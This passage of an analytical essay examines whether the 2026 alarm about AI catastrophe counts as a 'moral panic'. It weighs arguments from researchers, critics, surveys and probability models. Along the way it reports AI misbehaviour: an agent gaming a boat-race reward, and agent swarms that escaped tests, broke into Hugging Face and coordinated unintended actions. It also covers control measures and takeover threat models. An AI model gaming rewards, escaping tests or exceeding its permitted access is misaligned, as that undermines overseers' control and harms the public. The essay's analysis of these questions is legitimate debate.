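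Bengio answered the charge of hype by arguing that remarks such as "AIs just predict the next word" describe how a system works, whereas the danger depends on what it can do. He admitted that before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers had thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. He also granted that the chatbots of 2024 reasoned and planned less well than people, but he objected to critics who talked as though AI would stay at that level. This is a good answer to anyone who says that very capable AI will never come. It doesn't establish when such AI will arrive, and Bengio did not claim to know.

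On panic, he argued that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before deciding there is nothing to worry about. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has given the fullest defence of that standard. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that complained of "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

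Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management was aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later consulted put the actual risk at about one in 100.

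Price's principle bears on disproportion because the right amount of worry depends on the size of a danger as well as its likelihood. A critic who shows only that extinction is improbable has not shown that anyone is panicking. But the principle is only about which dangers deserve attention, not how alarmed people should be or which precautions are worth taking. Price discusses at length the harm of wrongly dismissing the danger but says almost nothing about the harm of slowing AI for no reason, which Andreessen measures in lives. Bengio weighs both, and would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later" than risk everyone's life to find it sooner.

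If even tiny probabilities matter, anyone with a terrible enough story could abuse the principle to stop any project. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. Price and Bengio both reply that the probabilities for AI are not tiny, and Bengio cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5 per cent. Their defence therefore rests on expert guesses. Bengio trusts these about as much as economists' long-term forecasts, and says they are not enough to drive policy on their own.

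Some critics have supplied arguments. When the programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the idea of superintelligence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counted 22 objections. Eleven were "inside-view" objections to the reasoning, and eleven were "outside-view" objections about matters such as what sort of people believe the idea. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) conceded that surface appearances are useful "only to a point", then listed eminent scientists to show that the appearances were good anyway. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a smaller worry, on the grounds that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Bengio's essay doesn't refute their argument, because it is mostly aimed at people who see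 no need to worry at all.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the same fault in AI ethics critics. He says that they rarely explain why the argument for existential risk is wrong, and that their explanations tend to fail when they do. He had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He places himself mainly in the safety camp, and his evidence is his own reading and conversations.

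Häggström also explains why AI safety and AI ethics need not compete for attention. If the total is fixed, attention to AI safety takes attention from AI ethics, but it may instead increase the total by making people think harder about AI in general. He cites two early studies that support this possibility, though he calls neither conclusive. One found that AI ethics had gained attention and resources during 2023, after the open letters on extinction. The other was an experiment in which people who read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics.

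### Fear as a fitting response

Jack Clark's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), the essay that provoked David Sacks's charge of "fear-mongering" in October 2025, began as a speech at a conference in Berkeley. Clark told the audience that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, but when he turned on the light, they were only a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he said, people have turned on the light and found "true creatures". He called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go and about making it safe, but said he was also "deeply afraid".

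Clark's bedroom story assumes the point in dispute. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary tool will say the light showed a pile of clothes. Clark warned that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose", which is true only if it is real. He makes the case better in a preamble to the published speech, where he says it makes no difference to him whether AI systems are truly self-aware, because they are frightening enough if nobody can fully explain or predict what happens inside them.

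Clark did offer some evidence. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI then, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The program was rewarded for a high score, and it learned to score without finishing the race. It kept driving in circles through the same barrel, hitting walls and catching fire. This is a clear case of training that produces an aim its engineers did not intend, which is the second step in the concerned researchers' argument. Clark also said that there is no difference between the boat and a language model that learns to be helpful from an imperfect score. That claim is too strong, because his colleagues could see what was wrong with the boat by watching it, and the serious worry about later systems is that watching may not be enough.

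Clark's remark in the speech that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" fits Sacks's theory fairly well, but the measures Clark proposed were modest. He wanted the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, and he thought he and his colleagues should spend less time persuading people and more time listening to them.

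In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", then gave two reasons for worrying more than he used to. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He argued that a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

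He had not always wanted to slow down. In 2023, he wrote, a pause "made little sense", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Someone whose alarm rises after particular events, for reasons others can check, does not look much like someone in a panic. His warning gives a period of six to twelve months, which ends between March and September 2027. People will be able to check the date, but the claim itself will be harder to test because he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of such an attack. This dated warning is also about economic damage rather than extinction.

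Amodei's plan has three parts: independent evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that the commercial race makes harm more likely, but objected that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He wanted people to take Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

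Emotion played a part in Bengio's change of mind. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the arguments for years but did not take them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. A critic could call this proof that he is reacting emotionally, but it could equally mean that he had been ignoring a sound argument because it felt remote. Bengio also wrote, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Feelings can bias judgment towards reassurance as well as alarm, so his story doesn't show how large the danger is.

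### More than a thousand signatures

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk that AI would become too capable for anyone to understand or control. Because competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to back international work on the rules and technical methods needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

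The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The total later reached 1,171 and then about 1,337, by the count in Clark's newsletter. The signatories included Amodei, Clark, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

The request was narrower than some of the coverage suggested, including ABC7's headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories wanted the option to slow down but, as Stan pointed out, did not ask anyone to do so yet. The letter does not mention extinction, and the personal comments beneath it vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity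 and asked companies to introduce it more carefully.

The letter weakens two of the accusations. A hoax would now need more than a thousand participants at rival companies, and critics can no longer say that only outsiders who don't understand the technology are worried. The letter also shows employees who kept quiet, perhaps because they assumed their colleagues weren't worried, that others are worried too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

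The signatures are weaker evidence of danger than their number suggests. Nobody has said how many employees saw the letter and chose not to sign. Signing was also fairly safe for people at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employers agreed with the letter. The signatories work together, read the same internal results and hear the same arguments, so they may all be making the same mistake.

Statisticians have a formula for this last problem. Suppose *n* people each estimate something, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 1,171 people and a correlation of just 0.1, that comes to about ten, and ten well-informed people are still worth listening to. The figure is only an illustration, because the signatories gave no estimates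 and nobody has measured how far their errors coincide.

People can also reasonably copy a belief because many others have endorsed it, which Lichtenberg calls an "information cascade". Each later endorsement then adds less information than the one before. This may have happened with Coxon's post.

A change of mind can therefore be stronger evidence than a long list of names. Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned that "most people could die" and announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). This shift suggests that new evidence changed his mind, but he is one person, and other experts of similar standing have not changed theirs.

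### Keeping quiet to avoid ridicule

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger thought that ridicule could add to the danger. Their 2020 report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed poor public discussion among the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. People may stop taking the subject seriously because it reminds them of films, or because views on it have become a sign of political loyalty. Critch and Krueger cited a 2013 argument by Brysse and colleagues that climate scientists may systematically understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers do the same, the public will think they are less worried than they are, and the few who speak up will seem more eccentric.

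It is hard to tell whether AI researchers understate the risk of extinction, because they have no record of past predictions to check. Climate scientists publish projections that others can later compare with measured temperatures, which gives some check on whether they understated the warming.

Most of the evidence is testimony from people on the worried side. Häggström recalls that until about 2022, AI safety researchers treated talk of slowing AI as more or less taboo, for fear of sounding like Luddites. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections, includes the suggestion that researchers should avoid discussing the risks in public, since doing so might cost the field its funding and invite regulation. It also suggests that many of them suffer from "Terminator-aversion", a tendency to associate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could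 speak freely, but an employee of any large company might feel the need to leave for that reason, whatever critics call the subject.

By 2024 the pressure seemed to be easing. Bengio wrote that year that people no longer systematically ridiculed extreme risks. In 2026 more than a thousand employees signed a public letter, and the head of Anthropic's alignment science team posted his odds of human extinction on X and kept his job. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether fear of being called a doomer still keeps some of them quiet. Critch and Krueger had recommended checking whether researchers feel comfortable giving their honest views. Such a survey would need to include the sceptics, because people who think the danger is exaggerated may be the ones who hold back at a company whose chief executive signs the letter.

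Even solid evidence that people were silenced would not show that they were right. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price describes a "reputation trap", in which scientists avoid a topic because anyone who takes it seriously loses standing. When he and the astronomer Martin Rees were planning their Cambridge centre in 2012, he remarked that some of its subjects seemed "a bit flakey", and they decided to lend those subjects the university's good name. Price mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who eventually won a Nobel Prize for showing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. But his main example is cold fusion, the claim, rejected by most physicists, that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can take place near room temperature. Its supporters complain of ridicule just as concerned AI researchers do. Price and his colleagues acknowledged that far more fringe ideas have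 failed than triumphed.

### "AI risk deniers"

On the day Trump called the fear a hoax, the left-wing American magazine *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). The article pointed to a summer of reports about agents that had escaped their tests, at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. In the subheading, the magazine told readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". David Futrelle is a journalist, not an AI researcher, but his side uses "denier" to dismiss its opponents, as the critics use "panic".

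The word "denier" should have to meet the same standard as "panic". Both charges say that someone's alarm is out of proportion to the danger, so both need an independent estimate of the danger. The term is familiar from climate politics, where deniers reject decades of temperature measurements. Somebody who said that no AI agents had broken into Hugging Face would be denying an established fact, and Trump came close to this when he included "all other things bad" in the hoax. But the claim that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade is a forecast, and calling Narayanan and Kapoor deniers for disputing it would treat it as settled.

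Concerned researchers also explain their opponents' beliefs by psychology or money. Bengio wrote that accelerationist arguments often come from very rich people and lobbyists with a financial interest in speed, and Clark said that some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. Häggström reasoned that if AI ethics critics had strong arguments they would use them, so their confidence must have another source. He suggested that some had made so many jokes about *The Terminator* that they had come to believe them. He also thought that people who see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone alike. He called this the most speculative part of his essay, while Andreessen gave no such caveat when he called the other side a cult. Häggström's speculation is still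 a poor substitute for his arguments elsewhere in the essay.

Sceptics do much the same. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the arguments of speakers on both sides, records six who blamed delays in AI safety on complacency, self-censorship or denial. Other speakers attributed the fear of catastrophe to fiction and culture, and one attributed it to male anxiety about status.

### Criticism from their own side

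Critch and Krueger listed alarmism first among the things that could ruin the discussion. They wrote that if concerned researchers raise too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable, people will stop listening to them, as the villagers stopped listening to the boy who cried wolf.

Amodei's remark about 2023 is also a criticism of allies, since Bengio had signed that year's letter calling for a pause. Häggström used to defend work on AI risk with longtermist arguments. He still thinks the main one is valid, but he now considers it a roundabout way to persuade people who could die themselves, and thinks it may make the danger sound less urgent.

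Precise numbers are another weakness. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent circulated widely, although he had offered it as a personal view. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events "are not measurements", and that some serious researchers put the figure near zero. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That conveys how worried she was, but there is no agreed scale for how close an attack comes to a takeover.

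In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from November, Amodei (2026) objects to how people use such figures. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their systems and on what governments require, so AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. An estimate of 10 per cent therefore means little unless the person giving it also says what they expect companies and governments to do.

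Predicted dates have been no more reliable. In 2020, Cotra's detailed forecast put transformative AI about three decades away, with a wide margin of uncertainty. By 2024, according to Häggström, many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years, and they were shortest among people close to the San Francisco companies. These researchers moved their dates earlier as AI improved, whereas a religious group whose doomsday fails to arrive usually postpones it. This suggests the researchers were responding to evidence. But careful people in the field also revised their expectations by decades within about four years, which is a good reason to be wary of Jacob Coxon's date of 2030.

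## Whether calling a fear a panic is evidence against it

Being wary of a forecast such as Coxon's is a reason to check it. People who call it a panic often write as though they had already done so. Set out in full, their argument is short:

1. The fear of AI catastrophe is a moral panic.
2. In a moral panic, the alarm is greater than the danger.
3. So the alarm about AI catastrophe is greater than the danger.

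The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premise about moral panics in general is true by definition, since disproportion is part of what sociologists mean by the term. The remaining premise is that this fear is a moral panic. To establish that, a critic has to compare the alarm with the danger and find the danger smaller, which is already the conclusion. A critic who has made this comparison can publish the estimate without the word "panic", which adds nothing to it, while a critic who hasn't made it is assuming the conclusion.

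One way to avoid the circularity is to define a panic by what an observer can see, such as sudden and widespread alarm with lurid headlines. Anyone who read the newspapers in September 2026 could confirm that the fear of AI was a panic in that sense. But under this definition, a panic isn't necessarily out of proportion to the danger, so anyone who cites the panic as evidence against the fear has to show from past cases that alarms of this kind are usually exaggerated.

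The two meanings are easy to confuse. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a similar problem in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force, so people transfer their feelings to whatever the word now covers. In one of his examples, people who admire "culture", meaning wide reading and knowledge of the arts, hear that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity, and start to admire that instead. Adam Thierer's broad definition of a technopanic can have this effect, whether or not he intended it, because "panic" still suggests a loss of self-control even when the response is justified.

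### Explaining a belief and refuting it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from or why people believe it. The German chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves in the laboratory, even though daydreaming is a poor method in chemistry.

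C. S. Lewis made fun of a common form of the mistake in *Bulverism*, an essay from the 1940s. He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father is arguing, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because it is enough to assume that he is wrong and explain how he became so silly. Lewis also imagined a man who believes that he has a large balance at the bank. Somebody has to do the sum to find out whether this is wishful thinking, and the man's psychology becomes relevant only if the sum shows that he is wrong.

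Andrew Sharp's column of 18 September contains a good deal of Bulverism, which is dismissing a belief by explaining why people hold it rather than showing that it is false. Sharp explained his indifference to the warnings by saying that "some people are just crazy", and called today's AI leaders "jittery and off-putting and profoundly secular". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reported that he and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic think people at those companies work with "a religious energy". Both descriptions may be accurate, but people who fit them can still be right about the risk.

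The origin of a belief does matter when other people rely on the believer. Hardly anyone can check Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, so those who accept it are trusting him, and they can reasonably ask how he reached it and whether he would have said the same if AI were safe. If people at AI companies become afraid simply because their colleagues are, their fear is no better evidence of danger than a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is of a room's temperature. Readers would then have one less reason to believe in the danger, but no new reason to believe that AI is safe, and any argument they can check directly would be unaffected.

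Lambert grants that the insiders bet on AI early and "have been right again and again" about what it would be able to do, but he also thinks that working among people who share such views distorts anyone's judgment. Their record on capabilities is some reason to trust them about how good AI will get, but less reason to trust them about whether it will kill everyone. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning for making sure that it has the aims its makers intend. This statement requires less trust than a estimate of the odds of extinction, which nobody can know, because he leads the company's work on alignment and can know whether it has a plan.

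### What panic-like coverage is worth

If "panic" refers only to visible features, the argument becomes a claim about probability, and Bayes' rule gives a way to test it. The rule compares how often the evidence appears when a claim is true with how often it appears when the claim is false.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alarms concern real dangers, so the starting estimate for any one alarm is 10 per cent. Suppose also that panic-like coverage accompanies 90 per cent of the real dangers and 80 per cent of the false alarms. Then 90 real dangers and 720 false alarms get such coverage, and 90 out of 810 is about 11 per cent, so seeing the coverage should make a reader slightly more worried. If the coverage instead accompanies 50 per cent of the real dangers and 90 per cent of the false alarms, the estimate falls to about 6 per cent.

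| Real dangers with panic-like coverage | False alarms with panic-like coverage | Real dangers among all alarms with such coverage | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 90 of 810 | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | 50 of 860 | 6% |
| 9% | 99% | 9 of 900 | 1% |

These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. But they show that calling a fear a panic is evidence against it only if panic-like coverage is more common among false alarms than among real dangers. To bring the estimate down from 10 per cent to 1, it would have to be eleven times as common.

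There are reasons to think the true figures are much closer together. Four of the five features of a moral panic also appear around real dangers. Lambert said Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread partly because "fear sells", since it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. If he is right, fear sells newspapers whether the danger is real or imaginary, so readers can learn very little about which it is from the tone of the coverage.

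A critic would do better to look for features that are much more common in false alarms than in justified ones, such as the false atrocity stories on Erich Goode's list. The break-in at Hugging Face, which had raised public interest in AI before Coxon resigned, is not such a story, because it happened.

### Twenty false alarms

Other critics argue from history, as Andreessen does with his list of past technology panics. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a way to estimate the chance that the next alarm is true from such a record. If *s* out of *n* past alarms were true, that chance is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Twenty false alarms and no true one give 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. The estimate never reaches zero, because no finite record can rule out a rare event.

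The formula assumes at the outset that every possible rate of true alarms is equally likely. Another standard starting assumption gives 1 in 42 instead of 1 in 22. More importantly, the formula treats the alarms as alike, so that whether one came true is evidence about the next. Fear that the radio would ruin children has little in common with fear of losing control of AI agents. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI risk has "no useful reference class", meaning no set of similar past events to count. They make this argument against people who estimate the probability of extinction, but it applies equally to the 1 in 22.

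The record also has to be complete, and people who collect false alarms tend to leave out warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Adding those two raises the estimate to 3 in 24, or 12.5 per cent. For extinction, the record can only contain false alarms, because nobody would have survived to record a warning that came true. A critic who chose the 20 cases because they looked like panics has already taken that resemblance into account, and can't lower the estimate again by pointing out that the fear of AI looks like a panic too.

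Suppose the 1 in 22 estimate is right anyway. That is more than twice the chance of about 2 per cent that astronomers gave early in 2025 for the asteroid YR4 hitting the Earth in 2032. They took more measurements until they knew it would miss. Whether to take precautions as well as measurements depends on how well the precautions would work and how much harm they would do. At 1 in 22, a precaution with a one-in-ten chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth taking if it would do less than a 220th of the harm the catastrophe would. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that limit is about 36 million deaths. A critic who accepts the estimate can still oppose a particular precaution, but has to argue that it wouldn't work or would do enormous harm.

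### Why reach is not evidence

The idea of an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, comes from *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They started from the psychological finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. They added that some people repeat a fear, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they would lose friends or votes by disagreeing.

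One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. In 1978 residents campaigned over the leaking waste, the national press covered the story, and the government moved hundreds of families away. Two years later Congress passed a law to clean up toxic sites across the country. They thought the alarm went well beyond the evidence about residents' health. They wanted expert bodies to examine such fears before lawmakers acted, but accepted that a cascade can also draw attention to a real, neglected danger.

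In a simple version of a model that the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published in 1992, the size of a cascade is little evidence of whether it is right. Each person starts undecided and receives one private clue, which is right two times out of three. They then give their opinions in turn. If the first two people's clues agree, the third person does best to join them even with a clue that disagrees, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. The first two are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine, so a cascade that starts this way is right four times in five, even after 100 million people have joined.

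Sunstein's later writing shows how tempting it is to infer from people's behavior that their fear is exaggerated. In a Bloomberg column at the end of February 2020, he attributed panic about the coronavirus to a cognitive bias. He wrote that nobody could yet specify the size of the threat, but also that many people were more frightened than they had reason to be. The second claim is hard to establish without some idea of the threat's size. A month later, he used cost-benefit figures to defend strict measures against the virus.

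*AI #185*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter on AI, instead describes September 2026 as a "preference cascade", another idea that Kuran developed. People hide an opinion because they think they are alone, then express it once others do, so views that many already held seem to appear overnight. "Finally, everyone is actually saying the thing, out loud," Mowshowitz wrote. There is some evidence for this among employees of AI companies, more than a thousand of whom had signed the letter on pacing AI before Coxon resigned. For the public, anonymous surveys from before and after the post would help to show whether it revealed fear or created it, but they would not measure the danger itself.

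Reassurance can also spread on weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) noted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that interest in their sceptical essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They called this "strange" and asked how good a person's evidence could have been if one product changed that person's view of where AI was going.

### Overheated coverage and the claim underneath

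Sharp's complaint about the coverage is stronger than his remarks about personalities. He argues that people in the field amplify everything that seems to confirm their fears "in ominous terms and without qualification", and that people busy with jobs and families then hear that AI agents have formed a conspiracy. He thinks some reporting on the Hugging Face attack was too dramatic, given how little damage followed. These criticisms may all be fair, but news coverage can exaggerate a danger that is real.

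Sharp also gives reasons that do bear on the danger. Making a biological weapon that kills billions would be very hard. Launching nuclear missiles takes several people, and even Russia's "dead hand" system, built to strike back if the country's leaders are dead, reportedly needs a human to activate it. Most large banks keep copies of their records offline, so an attacker could not erase them all. Readers can check each of these reasons and find its limits. Backup bank records would not protect a power grid, for example, and a launch procedure that requires several people might not prevent a launch if a machine deceived them all.

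He concedes more than many critics do. He is sure some form of self-improving AI will exist soon, if it doesn't already, and he can imagine escaped agents roaming the internet and paying for their computing power with scams. He doubts they would have "malicious designs" or that people would be unable to respond. The argument for concern doesn't require malice, so the remaining disagreement is over whether people could still stop them.

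### Sceptics who argue about how AI works

Narayanan and Kapoor think people could stop a highly capable AI from gaining power. In their description, the fear is that growing capability gives AI power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. On their account, concerned researchers expect a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever anyone does, so they focus on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power, and they suggest audits, constant monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and "least privilege", the rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires.

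Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anybody trusted it with large ones. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. Critics who use the word "panic" seldom offer anything as easy to check as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

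The Hugging Face attack was a problem for one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They had written that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, when slow adoption by customers could offer no protection. The attack is more ambiguous evidence about their claims on control. OpenAI had left its agents a route to the internet, which the principle of least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs) would have ruled out, so a known precaution might have prevented the attack. But they had also expected market forces to push companies towards good control, and a leading company had failed to take that precaution.

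They later refined their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), stressing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability. They argue that restricting models would gain only a few months before others caught up, and that governments should instead work on resilience, for example by testing the security of hospitals and power grids and improving the screening of synthetic biology orders. They admit that the federal government is bad at this work.

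In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He was not especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. By November he and Kapoor were treating it as a subject for research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new organisation whose work will include gathering evidence on the prospects for recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much of the original essay, including the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that control is enough without alignment.

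In *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay from earlier in 2026, Lambert explains in more detail why he does not expect a discontinuity. He agrees that AI now helps to build AI, but expects so much friction that progress will look more like a straight line than an explosion. He argues that agents are good at improving one measurable score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He also expects people to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

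His main argument is that extra agents bring diminishing returns, which he illustrates with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share *p* of a job can run in parallel on *n* workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). Suppose that 90 per cent of AI research can run in parallel and the rest has to wait for the judgment of a few people. A hundred agents then make the work about 9 times as fast, and 10,000 make it just under 10 times as fast.

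A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one, so "lossy" need not mean slow. The limit also depends on people continuing to do the 10 per cent. If AI left them only 1 per cent, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. The recent acceleration that Amodei reported is evidence against Lambert's view, although Lambert warned that a curve that later flattens out "feels like an exponential" at the start. Evidence can gradually settle this dispute. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a series of simple models of how AI might speed up AI research, which METR's economists built to forecast whether progress will accelerate.

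In his September essay, Lambert put the chance of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing", but he thought cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks were well worth debating. He believed Coxon was sincere. He found some comfort in the agent swarms, because "when you squint, the AIs are doing what we told them to do." A reader objected in a comment that the agents were never supposed to coordinate, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown a serious risk of losing control without recursive self-improvement. Slower progress would give people more time to correct such failures once they noticed them. In some cases, Lambert wrote, OpenAI did not learn of the hacks for weeks.

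## Whether the people giving the warnings gain from them

Nathan Lambert thinks Jacob Coxon is wrong about extinction but believes he is sincere. Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and several AI ethics critics are more suspicious of the AI companies, and they all point to what the companies stand to gain. Their suspicion mixes three claims:

- warnings of catastrophe make an AI company more valuable, because its product sounds powerful;
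- warnings lead to rules that big companies can afford and small rivals cannot;
- the people giving the warnings do not believe them.

Only the claim that the people giving the warnings don't believe them is an accusation of lying, and evidence for the other two claims does little to support it. A roofer who warns that a roof is about to collapse will earn money from the repair, but may still believe the warning and be right.

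The American blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger from AI seriously, calls stories of a corporate plot "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". These arguments work well against the charge of lying but less well against the claims about profit.

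### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander starts with the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton used to work at Google. Alexander also names people who put money at risk, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. His refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.

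A survey is better evidence than a list of names, since anyone can choose names to suit a case. Alexander cites one from 2024, in which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the previous round of the survey, run in October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Each person received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

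| What would cause it | People asked | Median answer | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Nearly everyone also answered a more general question. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5 per cent, but 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

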